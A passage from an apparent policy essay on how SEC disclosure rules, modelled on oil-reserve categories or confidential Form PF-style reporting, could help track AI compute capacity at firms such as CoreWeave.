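One of the opponents' main arguments was that the SEC was trying to make environmental policy when its job is to protect investors. They would say much the same about a rule designed to help the government find dangerous training runs. The SEC could correctly reply that chips and power are central to a neocloud's value, but that argument still depends on materiality, so it would justify detailed reporting by CoreWeave and very little by Microsoft.

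Congress required the minerals rule, while the SEC chose to write the climate rule and could abandon it after an election. Companies were still filing under the minerals rule more than a decade later, despite the court's decision. A lasting compute disclosure rule would probably need its own law. The current SEC is trying to shorten companies' reports, so it is unlikely to write such a rule on its own.

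#### Oil reserves as a model

Oil companies once had a problem similar to that of "contracted power". A company can announce that a field holds a billion barrels, but investors need to know how much it can produce. The SEC therefore defines "proved" reserves as those that a company can recover with reasonable certainty under existing economic conditions. If the company uses a statistical estimate, there must be at least a 90% chance of recovering that amount or more.

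The rules divide proved reserves into developed reserves, which existing wells can produce, and undeveloped reserves, which usually need new wells. A company can generally count undeveloped reserves only if it plans to drill within five years. It must also report how much it converted from undeveloped to developed each year, and explain why any large amounts have stayed undeveloped for five years or more.

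A similar system for compute could look like this:

| Oil category | Equivalent for compute | What CoreWeave published for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved developed | Chips installed and working | More than 1.7 GW of active power |
| Proved undeveloped | Chips on order, with a building, power and a delivery date | No separate figure; part of the 2.9 GW that was contracted but inactive |
| Probable or possible | Power secured, but no chips ordered | No separate figure; the rest of the 2.9 GW |

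The yearly account of conversions would be especially useful. In November 2025, CoreWeave told investors that capacity was late but did not publish a list of the sites. Under a rule like the one for oil, it would have had to report how much planned capacity had opened on time and explain long delays. A standard unit would also help. Export officials already measure chips by total processing performance, so a company could report one total for Hopper and Blackwell chips that accounts for their different speeds.

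Standard definitions make false figures easier to punish, though they don't guarantee honest ones. In 2004 the oil company Shell cut its reported proved reserves by about 4.5 billion barrels, nearly a quarter of the total, and later paid the SEC $120 million to settle the case. The SEC could bring that case because it had a definition to compare the figures with. It has no such definition of "active power". If CoreWeave began to include cooling in that figure, the total would rise even if the company added no chips.

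The oil model has limits too. It applies only to companies that file with the SEC and for which oil and gas are important. They report reserves by region or country, which would be too broad for a register of clusters. They also don't have to report who burns their oil, so disclosure on this model wouldn't identify the end users of compute.

A smaller step, which needs no new rule, would be for SEC staff to write to CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN to ask what each company's power figures include. SEC guidance from 2020 already asks companies to define each measure they use to discuss their results and to consider explaining any change in how they calculate it. The companies' answers wouldn't bring back the GPU count, but they would make the megawatt figures much easier to compare.

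### Reporting in confidence instead

The SEC also runs a system closer to what a compute register would need. Since 2012, firms that manage hedge funds and other private funds have reported to it on Form PF. The SEC shares these reports with the council of regulators that watches for threats to the financial system, but the public sees only totals. Congress ordered the reporting after officials found during the 2008 financial crisis that they knew little about the positions of large private funds. In 2023 the SEC added a requirement for large hedge fund managers to report certain emergencies within 72 hours.

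A reporting rule for compute could fill most of the gaps in investor filings. It could cover private companies and set its threshold in chips instead of dollars, so a 32,000-GPU cluster would count the same at Microsoft as at Lambda. It could also require addresses, customers' names, planned training runs and emergency contacts, though companies would be less willing to publish these details.

Confidential reporting needs a new legal duty, which can disappear quickly, as the one in Biden's order did. The agency also has to be competent, because nobody outside can check its work. If officials failed to notice that two companies had reported the same chips, or that a company had left out a building, the mistake could last for years. Researchers, journalists and other governments would still depend on whatever companies chose to publish.

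Confidential reporting is clearly better for the checklist as a whole, because the fields that filings cover worst are the ones companies most want to keep private. But an agency would still want the filings as a check on confidential reports. It could compare a company's reported megawatts with the total it gives investors, and its reported equipment purchases with its audited accounts. A company that wanted to hide a large cluster would then have to mislead investors too, and risk a lawsuit from them if they found out.
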